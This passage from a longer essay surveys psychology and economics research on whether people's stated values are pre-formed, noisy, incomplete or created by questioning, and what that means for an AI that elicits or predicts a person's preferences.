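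When people faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Answers were steadiest when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and much less steady when the facts were evenly divided. People were also less consistent if they weighed more facts or took longer to decide. Simple carelessness would not predict this, because careless people tend to answer quickly.

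Keswani and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the weight they gave to each fact had changed. The results divided the participants into groups:

- In one group of 55, individual answers varied but the weights stayed fairly steady. This is what noise around a settled view would look like.
- In another group of 153, both the answers and the weights changed a good deal. These people answered faster than the 55, so carelessness may explain more of their instability.
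- The remaining 196 gave steadier answers and came to rely on fewer facts over time.

The last change may mean that people worked out what mattered most to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide, or that they got tired and took a shortcut, in which case the earlier answers are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices alone rarely show why someone changed, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

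### What a series of answers can separate

Suppose the interviewer offers a choice between A, ten years with daily help, and B, eight independent years, many times and in two wordings. One wording mentions length of life first and the other mentions independence first. Three patterns point to different causes:

| Chooses A when length of life comes first | Chooses A when independence comes first | Likely explanation |
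|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | A preference for A, either weak or reported with noise |
| 90% | 10% | An answer constructed from whatever the wording brings to mind |
| 50% | 50% | Indifference, or no ranking |

The interviewer has to analyse the answers to the two wordings separately. Someone who chooses A 90 per cent of the time under one wording and 10 per cent under the other averages 50 per cent, and would look indifferent if the answers were pooled. Pooling people causes the same problem, because a group in which half always choose A and half always choose B also averages 50 per cent.

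He also needs a lot of answers. A person who really chooses A 70 per cent of the time will choose it five times or fewer in ten tries about 15 per cent of the time. A person who tosses a coin will choose it seven times or more about 17 per cent of the time. Ten answers per wording are usually enough to expose a swing from 90 to 10 per cent, but not to tell 70 from 50. Simple repeat agreement is even less informative. If someone chooses A with probability p on each independent occasion, the chance that two of her answers match is

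p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose a person answers a two-option question independently in two interviews, choosing the option they favor with probability 0.7 each time. Their answers will match with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, only slightly above the 0.50 expected from coin tosses. Low agreement between two interviews is therefore compatible with a real leaning, which is a reason not to call every unstable answer a non-attitude.

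The first row of the table still combines a weak preference with a noisy one. In the Boltzmann model, a 70 per cent share for A fixes only the product of how much better A is and how reliably the person picks the better option. The interviewer can separate the two by improving B in steps. If adding one month of independent life to B brings A's share down to 50 per cent, A's advantage was worth only a month to her. If it takes an extra year, she had a substantial preference but reported it very noisily.

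A value that someone holds but cannot state produces different evidence from an absent one. A man who always takes the quieter flat will choose consistently however the options are worded, though the prices he names and the reasons he gives may vary from day to day. An interviewer learns more from watching him choose than from asking him to explain.

### A small bonus on one side

To separate the two explanations of the 50–50 row, the interviewer can add a small bonus to one option. If the teacher finds A and B equally good, then A with an extra month of life (A+) should beat B:

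A ~ B and A+ > A together imply A+ > B

When a person prefers neither of two options, A and B, a slightly improved version of A, called A+, can test whether she is indifferent between them. If she prefers A+ to A but not to B, she was not indifferent. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

A model that the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed in 1962 shows how a preference can resist a bonus. As Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, set it out, the person has a set U of utility functions instead of one, and ranks p at least as high as q only when they all agree:

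p ≽ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U

The graduate who cannot rank law and music has a preference that could be extended into different full rankings, called completions. Suppose one completion is a function that emphasises security and gives law 10 and music 6, while another emphasises creative work and gives law 5 and music 9. A bonus that adds one point to law changes the scores to 11 against 6 and 6 against 9, so the functions still disagree. Both would rank law higher only if the bonus were worth more than four points.

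Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested the bonus on people recruited online. Some compared careers at two similar law firms, and others compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist. Of those who at first ranked neither law firm above the other, 85 per cent preferred the one that then offered two extra holidays. Of the 42 who at first ranked neither law nor art above the other, only 9 preferred law with the extra holidays, and 33 (79 per cent) still ranked neither higher. In a second study, 60 per cent of people comparing sport with an evening out stayed undecided after the bonus, while most people comparing two fitness clubs chose the one with the bonus.

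The test is only valid for people who want the bonus. To check who did, Messerli and Reuter asked whether a law career with the two holidays was better than the same career without them. Of the 33 who had stayed undecided, 20 said it was. The other 13 may have thought two holidays too trivial to matter, or clicked the same answer again out of habit. So 20 of the original 42 gave answers that fit an incomplete preference and rule out indifference.

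Even these answers have more than one explanation. A person might have a definite preference but be unable to identify it because the options are so close in value. Messerli and Reuter think this unlikely because the bonus should then have helped. But it would not help if she was unsure of the difference by more than the value of two holidays. *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises another possibility, that "better than" may be too vague to apply, and holds that the test cannot distinguish this from true incomparability. In both cases, the practical result is similar for someone eliciting values, because the person's own standards do not yet produce a ranking.

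Messerli and Reuter also tested whether a large enough bonus would make the options comparable. They asked 71 people who had not ranked law above or below architecture how many additional holidays would settle their choice. The average was about nine. They reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would switch only to get the holidays, so those who valued holidays most should ask for the fewest. They found almost no correlation between how much people valued holidays and how many they asked for (−0.07), and concluded that people could compare the careers roughly. This is weak evidence because it rests on a null result from a small sample. Participants also had to answer on a scale from 0 to 21, so they could not say that no number of holidays would be enough.

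Noise complicates the test too. Suppose the teacher chooses A+ over A 90 per cent of the time. If she is indifferent between A and B and equally noisy in every comparison, she should also choose A+ over B about 90 per cent of the time, so a share of 52 per cent would count against indifference. But two different lives are harder to compare than two versions of one life, so her choices between A+ and B may well be noisier. The interviewer can partly allow for this by raising the bonus in steps. A noisy but indifferent person should choose A+ more than half the time from the first step, and more often with each increase. Someone with an incomplete preference may show no change over several steps before she starts to favour A+.

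### Letting people decline to choose

Experiments usually force participants to choose, so people who have no ranking of the options still appear to prefer one. Economists have tried several ways of letting people decline to choose while still giving them a reason to answer honestly.

Nielsen and Rigotti gave participants a reason to admit when they did not know their preference. The 639 participants compared pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They had four possible answers: they preferred the first gamble, they preferred the second, they ranked the two exactly the same, or they did not know how they ranked them. An algorithm then estimated each participant's tastes from the definite answers and used the estimate to pick a gamble for them from a new pair. A guess could therefore distort the algorithm's estimate, while a "don't know" had no effect on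 it.

In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, about 39 per cent of participants said "don't know" at least once when comparing gambles, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. They seemed to understand how "don't know" differed from indifference. When both gambles were identical, 93 per cent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know. Participants tended to report indifference when the gambles had similar payoffs and to say "don't know" when the gambles were further apart. When other participants were given deliberately complicated or partly hidden payoffs, 76 per cent said "don't know" at least once.

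Participants might have been unsure what the word meant rather than what they preferred. To check, Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability of winning. About the same share, 37 per cent, said "don't know" at least once. So the "don't know" answers came mostly from how people felt about risk, and more information about the odds would not have removed them.

Nielsen and Rigotti also made the same participants answer every question again without the option to say "don't know". People reversed 14 per cent of the definite preferences they had stated when they had that option, and 95 per cent reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these people had incomplete preferences without realising it. The 95 per cent figure adds little support, because if each person had an independent 14 per cent chance of reversing each of about 45 preferences, roughly 999 people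 in 1,000 would have reversed at least one. People reversed most often on the questions to which others answered "don't know", which is better evidence, though choices between nearly equal options could also produce that pattern.

Another approach charges people for waiting. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for more time, because she can take either option and lose nothing. In *Are preferences complete?* (2006), Danan and Ziegelmeyer let participants postpone a choice between lotteries at a small cost, and concluded from how many did so that preferences were significantly incomplete. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes a similar design with 75 decisions and an "I'm not choosing now" option. If a participant's payment depended on a postponed decision, they had to make it at the end and lost 0.50 euros or pounds. Paying to wait rules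 out plain indifference, but someone might also pay because she hopes to learn something or dislikes deciding.

A third group of experiments lets people leave a choice to chance. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva gave students a list of choices between a sure amount, which rose from row to row, and a lottery with equal chances of $20 and nothing. In each row, students could take either option or set the odds of getting each. Someone who maximises expected utility would mix the options in at most one row, where they are equally good. On average the students mixed them for every sure amount from $5.30 to $11.90, and only 21 per cent never mixed in any of the three questions of this kind. That range is much too wide for indifference to explain. But Agranov and Ortoleva point out that students may have mixed because they liked spreading their chances or feared regret, and not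 because they had no ranking.

These methods measure slightly different things, which may be why "don't know" is rare in one experiment and mixing is common in another. Nielsen and Rigotti's figure is the more cautious estimate for simple gambles, because their participants had no reason to decline to answer unless they thought an answer would misrepresent them. But many of them could have reached an answer by adopting a rule on the spot, and the method would have counted that answer as a preference.

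### Discovered, imprecise, inherent or improvised

Researchers who accept this evidence still disagree about why people's answers are unstable. In 1996 the economist Charles Plott, who had earlier tried with David Grether to eliminate preference reversals, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. He suggested that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them. In his account, people's first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, and their later answers reflect what they want.

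Markets provide the best evidence for this. Slovic reports that reversals disappeared when Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) penalised inconsistency in repeated markets. Trading alone did not eliminate them, since Knez and Smith (1986) still found reversals when people could trade the bets. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) also found reversals when they turned inconsistent participants into money pumps.

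Participants may stop reversing without having discovered a preference. A player who loses money whenever his price and his choice disagree can learn to make them agree by changing either one. He may also copy the prices that other people pay. Plott's hypothesis would gain support if people who started in high-price markets and people who started in low-price markets came to the same values, then kept them in a new task with no penalties. If their values depended on the market they started in, that market would have helped create them. People can practice this way with bets and groceries, but the teacher cannot live her last ten years several times to find out which version she prefers.

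A more modest proposal is that preferences are imprecise. A person might value a bet at somewhere between $8 and $12, and pick a figure from that range when she has to. Butler and Loomes (2007) found that people's values for the long shot and the safer bet were not equally imprecise, and argued that this difference could produce the usual pattern, in which reversals are more common in one direction than the other.

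Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, tested the idea with Butler and Loomes's bets, paid in Chinese yuan. One bet gave a 70 per cent chance of ¥24 and the other a 25 per cent chance of ¥80. To find each person's range, they offered participants each bet against various sure amounts. Participants could pay ¥0.10 to choose for themselves or let a computer pick at random for free. More than half of the 175 participants used the random option over some range of sure amounts for at least one bet.

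Imprecision seems real, but people's answers also depend on the procedure. If imprecision were the whole explanation, people whose ranges for the two bets did not overlap should always choose the same bet, but 60 of these 119 people changed their choice at least once in nine repetitions. Shi and colleagues also simulated the experiment a million times, assuming that choices and prices came from the same imprecise values. Reversals occurred in 10 to 25 per cent of simulated cases, compared with 47.5 per cent in the real experiment. Reversals in the usual direction barely outnumbered opposite ones in the simulations, but outnumbered them by more than nine to one in the experiment. The simulations came much closer to the real results when choices and prices followed separate random processes.

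In "Will I Like a 'Medium' Pillow?" (2008), the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued that research on constructed preferences had neglected inherent ones. An inherent preference is a disposition to like or dislike something, and it may stay hidden until the person experiences the thing. The label on a pillow can easily sway a shopper, but after a night's sleep she knows whether the pillow suits her, and the label matters much less. In a later study of twins, Simonson and Aner Sela found signs that some likings, including for jazz and science-fiction films, are partly heritable. Inherent preferences would explain why people's answers come to agree after direct experience even if nobody has penalised them for inconsistency. They are a less promising explanation when a person has to weigh different kinds of goods against each other, because liking each good does not determine how much of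 one she would give up for another.

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater took almost the opposite position in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no inner store of beliefs, motives and values to consult. In his account, the brain improvises an answer each time, and people seem consistent because they draw on memories of what they thought and did before. He cites experiments in which someone picks one of two photographs, an experimenter secretly swaps them, and the person then explains why she chose the one she had rejected. These experiments show that people can invent reasons for a choice, but they are weaker evidence about whether people had a preference, since many pairs of photographs are almost equally appealing.

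Chater's view is hard to test against Simonson's because both allow for steady behaviour. A useful test would study people who have forgotten their earlier answers and face a trade-off unlike those they remember. If they still reach the same answer from different starting points, something more than precedent is guiding them. Improvisation is the better explanation if their answers vary with how the question is asked and become stable only once they remember having given them.

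### Where values look formed

The evidence for formed values is strongest when nearly all the considerations point the same way, as when seven of eight facts favour one patient. It is also fairly strong for simple gambles, where people repeated 86 per cent of the definite preferences they had stated, and for goods that people have tried often enough to know how they like them. Values look least formed when someone has to trade unlike things against each other, such as a legal career against an artistic one, or one patient's years on the waiting list against another's dependent children.

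The moral importance of a question is a poor guide to whether a value is absent or is hidden, noisy or weak. People can give very stable answers about which of two patients should receive a kidney if most of the facts favor the same patient. Their ratings of a chatbot's greeting can vary widely because nothing they value depends on it, and such ratings may need no further questions. If their answers about the kidney are unstable, that suggests they have relevant values but have not yet settled how those values fit together.

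Even the steadiest answers may not come from memory. Someone who has never compared two such patients can work out the easy case on the spot and reach the same result every time. An AI could then safely treat her answer as her preference, because asking again in a different way would be unlikely to change it. In the evenly divided case, the AI would be wrong to be as confident, and one more answer would do little to correct the mistake.

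## Measuring whether the question created the value

Suppose the retired teacher tells the interviewer that eight independent years are worth as much to her as ten years with daily help, a figure she works out on the spot. She may forget it by the weekend and, when her doctor offers a risky operation two years later, decide as she would have without the interview. Or the answer may stay with her, so that she comes to think of herself as someone who puts independence first and accepts the operation for that reason. She constructed her answer in both cases, but the interviewer created a value only in the second.

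### Asking some people and not others

A second interview cannot show which of these happened, because it also comes after the question. A researcher needs to know what similar people choose when nobody has asked them. He can assign people at random to two groups, put the question to only one group, and later observe a choice that both groups face. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the question. If B stands for the independent years, then:

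effect of asking = (share choosing B among those asked) − (share choosing B among those not asked)

This difference can be zero even if the question changed everyone, because shifts towards A and B can cancel out. To detect the change, the researcher can randomise the wording as well, so that one group hears about independence first, another hears about length of life first, and a third gets no question. If 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second later choose B, the wording has had a lasting effect, even though the two groups together average 50 per cent.

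The unasked group should read the same descriptions as the others. Otherwise the researcher cannot tell the effect of answering from the effect of learning what daily help involves. Someone with no visible link to the interview should offer the later choice, since people may repeat an answer just to look consistent.

The design needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent at the usual significance level. It also gives only averages, because no one can observe the same teacher both with and without the interview. The researcher can say how often a question creates values in people like her, but not whether it created hers.

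### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

For fifty years psychologists mostly used a different design. In 1956 Jack Brehm had people rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rose and the rejected item's fell. Researchers have commonly explained this "spreading of alternatives" by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict with what they have done (Lee and Holyoak, 2024). People are thought to reduce this discomfort by coming to like what they chose.

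Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that the same spread will appear even if nobody's preferences change, as long as ratings are a little noisy and choices depend partly on what people like.

Suppose 100 people rank fifteen art prints, and all of them put a landscape two places above a portrait. Because rankings are noisy, some of them really prefer the portrait. Offered a choice, 75 take the landscape and 25 take the portrait. They then rank the prints again with the same tastes as before. Those who took the landscape now put it three places ahead on average, and those who took the portrait put the portrait one place ahead. Across all 100 people, the landscape is still two places ahead (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2). But a researcher who measures how far each person's chosen print has gained on the rejected one gets a different picture:

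- **Landscape choosers:** from 2 places ahead to 3 ahead, a gain of 1
- **Portrait choosers:** from 2 places behind to 1 ahead, a gain of 3
- **Average gain:** (0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 3) = 1.5 places

The gain arises because the researcher sorts people by their choices, which reveal information about their preferences that the first ranking missed. A control group that makes no choice does not solve this problem if the researcher drops everyone who chose the lower-ranked print, as is common. This removes people who really preferred that print from the choice group but leaves such people in the control group.

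Chen and Risen found the same mistake in a study of four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. The children first chose between two of three stickers they liked equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third one. They took the rejected sticker only 37 per cent of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But suppose a child has a slight, fixed preference among stickers A, B and C, and picks A over B. Three rankings fit that choice: ABC, ACB and CAB. C is above B in two of them, so the child should pick B over C only about a third of the time, even with unchanged tastes.

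Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen prints twice to separate what a choice reveals from what it causes. Half the students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose afterwards. The chosen print gained 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 places in the second, where the choice came too late to cause the gain. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the traditional analysis of the same data would have shown a significant effect of choosing.

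Students in that experiment had little chance of receiving the print they chose, so they may have felt no need to justify the choice. In a second experiment, Chen and Risen promised 100 students the print they chose. The gains were 1.94 places for those who chose before re-ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after. This difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), so choosing may still have a real effect in addition to the statistical one.

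Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof of their claim. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be saved. The practical warning still holds, because the experiments found a spread before any choice was made.

### What remains after the correction

Researchers then repeated the work with designs that avoid the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that unpublished failures to find the effect explained it. This is good evidence that choosing changes how much people say they like things. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports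 no such change in an experiment that asked participants to compare the items.

Some corrected designs make sure the choice reveals nothing about the person. Sharot and colleagues (2010) had people rate holiday destinations and then pick between two of them blind, supposedly in a study of subliminal decisions. The researchers told them afterwards which destination they had picked. People's ratings shifted in favour of the destination they believed they had chosen, but not when a computer had chosen for them.

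A created value should affect what people do as well as how they rate things. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2023), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested this using later choices with real money. One target lottery paid £4.70 with a 32 per cent chance and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants chose between the target and a plainly worse copy, for example one with a 27 per cent chance of the larger prize. Others chose between the target and a plainly better copy. Anyone who prefers more money takes the target in the first case and rejects it in the second, so the researchers could decide at random who would choose it without deceiving anyone.

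All participants then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor worse. If choosing something makes people want it more, those who had taken the targets should have picked them more often. They picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. The analysis covered 586 people, slightly short of the 650 needed for a good chance of detecting an effect half the size of the one in the meta-analysis.

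This null result covers a narrow case. The odds and amounts were all on the screen, and picking the larger of two prizes did not require deciding what mattered more, whereas the teacher has to weigh different kinds of things without any figures. Alós-Ferrer and Granic did not test choices that involve a trade-off, and they describe how to study trade-offs using economic choices as an unresolved problem.

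### Which reasons come to mind first

Query theory explains how the wording of a question can affect an answer. The psychologist Eric Johnson and the marketing scholars Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed it to explain why owners ask more for an object than buyers will pay. In this theory, a person forms a value by asking herself a series of questions, such as what is good about the object and what is bad about it, and answering them from memory. She recalls the most reasons for the first question, because recalling one set of reasons temporarily makes competing reasons harder to recall.

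Sellers tend to start with an object's merits and buyers with reasons to keep their money. When Johnson, Häubl and Keinan told people to consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared. This is stronger evidence that the order affects prices than a list of people's reasons would be, because the researchers controlled the order.

Weber and Johnson's *Constructing Preferences from Memory* describes studies by Stephen Hoch that show how briefly this interference lasts. Hoch asked people for reasons why they would buy a product and reasons why they would not. They gave more reasons for whichever side he asked about first, and were more likely to predict they would buy the product if they had started with the reasons in favour. When he left a gap between listing the reasons and making the prediction, this advantage disappeared and the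 side they had considered last had more influence. Asking the teacher what she would miss if she needed daily help may therefore affect her answer that day without affecting what she wants next month.

### Considerations that move to support one option

People's views of the considerations can also shift while they decide. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) studied this with two imaginary job offers. One paid $800 above the industry average and gave more holiday, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. The other had a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 below average and gave little holiday.

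Students rated each feature before they knew about the offers and again when they decided. By then, those who chose the better-paid job thought more of its salary and minded the cubicle less, and those who chose the other job had moved the opposite way. Earlier experiments had found that most of this shift happens before the decision, so people are not just justifying their choice afterwards. Simon and colleagues explain that the features push a person towards one job, and her leaning towards that job changes how she sees the features. This process enlarges a small initial lead until the person feels able to decide, and they found no evidence that it reverses preferences.

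This matters for a system that asks about considerations separately and then adds them up. If it asks the teacher how much she values privacy just after she has chosen the independent years, it will probably record a higher figure than it would have the day before. It may then count that figure as independent support for her choice, even though the choice helped produce it.

### Saying what you think halfway through

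Rating one thing can affect how people rate the next, even when the first rating has no consequences. In *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014) showed people pairs of made-up adverts, one pleasant and one unpleasant. Participants always rated their feelings about the second advert, but on some trials they also rated the first, and on others they only looked at it. The adverts and their order were the same in both kinds of trial, so an ordinary order effect could not explain a difference in the second rating.

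In all three experiments, rating the first advert changed how people rated the second. According to the summary in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), people who had rated the first advert gave more extreme ratings to the second. A pleasant advert seemed more pleasant to people who had just rated an unpleasant one than to people who had only seen the unpleasant one.

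White and colleagues predicted this with quantum probability, which uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics but not the physics. Their model represents a person's feelings as an arrow of length one. If θ is the angle between the arrow and a line that stands for negative feeling, the probability of a negative rating is cos²θ. Seeing an advert turns the arrow by a fixed amount, and giving a rating moves it onto the line for the answer she gave.

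Suppose a pleasant advert leaves the arrow at 100 degrees from the negative line, and the line for positive feeling is at 90 degrees. An unpleasant advert then turns the arrow 40 degrees towards the negative line. If she only looked at the first advert, the arrow ends at 60 degrees and the probability of a negative rating is cos²60°, or 25 per cent. If she rated the first advert positively, the arrow moved to 90 degrees before the second advert and ends at 50 degrees, which gives 41 per cent. The experiments support the effect of rating the first advert more firmly than they support this model of it. A simpler explanation is that putting a reaction into words gives people something definite to compare the next advert with.

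Bessis and colleagues also describe an extension to criminal cases, in which judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people in Poland rated a defendant's guilt. Asking for a rating halfway through the evidence affected the final one, so legal training and a serious task don't prevent the effect. An interviewer who asks the teacher "how do you feel about it so far?" is also helping to form her answer, though he may think he is only checking on her.

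### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

The best-known evidence that a question can influence later valuations comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003). They asked MBA students whether they would buy products such as wine and a cordless keyboard for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with above-median numbers offered 57 to 107 per cent more than the others, depending on the product. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper computer accessory, whatever their number. Ariely and colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness", because the prices were sensible relative to one another but had an arbitrary starting point.

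In further experiments, people heard unpleasant sounds and said how much they would want to be paid to hear them again. An arbitrary first price kept influencing the amounts they asked for over a series of sounds. If this generalises, a person's answers may be consistent only because they all follow from an arbitrary first one.

Later studies found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure and found only very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated one of the original experiments with sounds and also found a weaker effect. Arbitrary numbers do influence some judgments, but these results are a reason not to assume that such numbers can double what people will pay.

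Weber and Johnson report in their review that an anchor affects later answers only if people have used it in a preliminary judgment, not if they have merely seen it. For an interviewer, asking the teacher "would you give up more or less than five years?" is therefore riskier than having the number five somewhere on the page.

### Defending an answer you never gave

The swapped photographs that Chater cites come from research on choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they did not make. Johansson and colleagues (2013) tested whether this affects people's later choices. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers used a card trick to hand some of them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. When they saw the same pairs again, they chose the face they had first rejected more often than they otherwise would have.

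The change cannot simply reflect what participants already preferred, because the researchers decided which answers to swap. The experiment therefore avoids Chen and Risen's objection, though the faces in each pair may have been closely matched.

Strandberg and colleagues (2018) used the same method with political opinions. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people, they altered some of the participants' questionnaire answers to show the opposite position. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. Their opinions moved towards the false answers, and this shift lasted at least a week. It was considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for the false answers.

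That last result is a problem for anyone who elicits values, because asking for reasons is a common way to check whether an answer is sincere. If the answer was recorded wrongly, asking the person to explain it can help lead them to hold the value it describes. A chatbot that misreads the teacher's reply and then asks "why does independence matter so much to you?" runs the same risk, even if nobody meant to deceive the teacher.

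### Surveys that change what people buy

An ordinary question can change behaviour. Weber and Johnson report that people who had answered one survey question about whether they intended to buy a personal computer bought about a third more computers over the following months than people who had not. They also describe an experiment in which students who predicted whether they would vote were more likely to vote. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect, or the mere-measurement effect.

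Later work suggests that the usual effect is much smaller. Wood and colleagues (2016) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), who looked only at health-related behaviour, found 0.09. If half of the people who weren't asked would act, asking would raise that share to roughly 60 per cent by the first estimate and 54 per cent by the second. Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003) repeated the voting experiment with a large sample and found no increase in turnout.

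These studies compare people who answered a question with people who did not, and many measure real behaviour, so they come closest to the design a researcher needs. But they do not always show that a value is new. *Effects of pretesting implicit self-determined motivation on behavioral engagement* sets out a common explanation, that answering a question makes related thoughts easier to bring to mind. Someone who already wanted a computer may buy one because the survey reminded her. To separate a reminder from a new value, researchers would have to study people with no prior leaning and check whether different wordings led them to different preferences.

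### How long the effects last

The evidence on duration looks contradictory at first:

| Evidence | Time since the question or choice | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary jobs (Simon and colleagues) | 10 to 15 minutes | Ratings had returned to their starting level in three of four groups |
| Imaginary jobs (Simon and colleagues) | One week | Ratings had returned to their starting level |
| Altered political answers (Strandberg and colleagues) | One week | Opinions were still closer to the false answers |
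| A question about buying a computer (Weber and Johnson) | Several months | Purchases were about a third higher |

The shifts in the first two rows faded quickly. In one pair of jobs, students' ratings favoured the job they chose by an average of 0.84 points before the decision, on a scale from −5 to +5. The figure rose to 1.56 at the decision and fell to 1.01 ten minutes later, not significantly different from the starting figure. The exception was a group that chose the better-paid job with the cubicle. Their ratings had not returned to the starting level after 15 minutes. Simon and colleagues expect that such shifts also fade within a week, since they did in the other experiment, which had 28 students.

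Every group in the job experiments made a decision, so there was no comparison group without one. A passing mood could have influenced both a student's choice and the ratings she gave just afterwards, and the ratings would then return to normal when the mood passed. The students also had little reason to keep their new views, because the jobs were imaginary and the researchers told them before the last ratings that the offers no longer existed. Simon and colleagues suggest that shifts may last longer when the features are new to a person or when she keeps returning to the decision. Both would be true of the teacher if she later discussed her answer with her family.

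PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people rated holiday destinations higher three years after choosing them, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than had a computer make it. The same pattern would appear if the choices had merely revealed what people already liked, because only a person's own choice reflects their tastes. The evidence that choosing changed their preferences therefore depends on how well the study corrected for this problem.

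### Practice makes answers steadier

Repeated choices may make preferences more stable even when a single choice does not. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argued that people construct preferences when they are new to a subject and develop steadier ones with experience. In their first experiment, 84 students evaluated unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. Some students only read descriptions or heard the noises. Others made 20 choices that were either easy, because one noise was plainly better, or hard, because each had advantages. Everyone then made 45 choices and rated the noises.

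Hoeffler and Ariely concluded that hard choices stabilised preferences fastest, though the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of inconsistent choices. The students who started with easy choices were the most confident, and those who started with hard ones were the least. Confidence is therefore a poor sign that someone has a settled value. A person who has answered only easy questions may feel sure because she has not yet faced a hard one.

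Their second experiment came closer to comparing people who were asked with people who were not. Half of 182 students chose between two products, such as microwave ovens or running shoes, while the other half only read about them. Afterward, those who had chosen gave narrower ranges for how much each feature mattered, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.055). The students were also estimating what mattered to the average student rather than to themselves.

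In the third experiment, 39 students made 12 choices among microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. Their choices conflicted with their final ratings 60 per cent of the time in the first half and 49 per cent in the second. Learning could explain the drop, but so could drifting preferences, because the students made their later choices closer in time to the ratings.

These results are compatible with those of Simon and colleagues, because a single decision can raise the appeal of one option for a few minutes, while a person can learn from many hard decisions which trade-offs she is willing to make. Hoeffler and Ariely observed people only within one session, so they did not test whether the steadier preferences lasted until the next day. We also can't tell from steadier preferences which value a person would have reached if the first question had been different.

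### When an AI asks the questions

In these experiments, the questions came from a person, a form or a program with a fixed script. None of the experiments used an AI that chooses each question based on the previous answer, and none followed people through months of conversation with one. They therefore don't show how large the effects would be with such an AI.

Bessis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same six criminal cases that the Polish participants had judged. Both models changed their ratings of guilt when the evidence came in a different order, and having to give a rating halfway through also affected both, though GPT-4o's pattern differed from the human one. The effects were smaller in GPT-5.2, but instructions to think carefully or justify the answer did not reliably remove them. These results are a reason not to use a model's simulated answers to check whether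 a series of questions is neutral for people, but they are not evidence about how people respond when a model questions them.

An AI interviewer could combine several things that had lasting effects in the experiments. It can ask many hard questions in a row, ask for reasons for each answer, and remind the person months later of what she said. Its record can also cause a problem even when the person forgets. If the AI stores the teacher's views just after she has decided, it may capture them at their most exaggerated. Ten minutes later she may care less about privacy than the record indicates, but the AI could keep using the higher figure for years.

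A developer could measure the question's effect on people directly. The AI would ask one random group of users about independence first, ask another about length of life first, and give a third the same information without a question. Some weeks later, all three groups would make a related choice through a service that has no access to the AI's record. An AI with access could use the record to arrange the options, which could make a user's first answer look like a lasting preference even if it wasn't.

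## Predicting a value that has not been formed

An AI could avoid the effects of questioning the retired teacher by predicting her answers instead. If it knew enough about her and people like her, it might never need to ask whether she would prefer ten years with daily help (A) or eight independent years (B). Today's systems predict such answers imperfectly, but even a perfect predictor could not determine which option she prefers if she had no settled ranking.

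### What perfect prediction would reveal

The argument for this limit has four steps:

1. For each way of asking, there is an answer the teacher would give, or at least a probability for each answer. A capable enough AI could learn all of these, including how her answer would change if the interviewer mentioned length of life before independence.
2. Where the answers agree, prediction can do the work of asking. If she would favour B however anyone put the question, an interview would not tell the AI anything new about which option she favours.
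3. Where the answers conflict, the AI knows which one each procedure would produce. More data or computing power would make this list more precise without removing the conflict.
4. To treat one answer as her value, the AI needs a reason to favour one procedure. No further fact about the answers supplies that reason, because each is what she would say under its own procedure.

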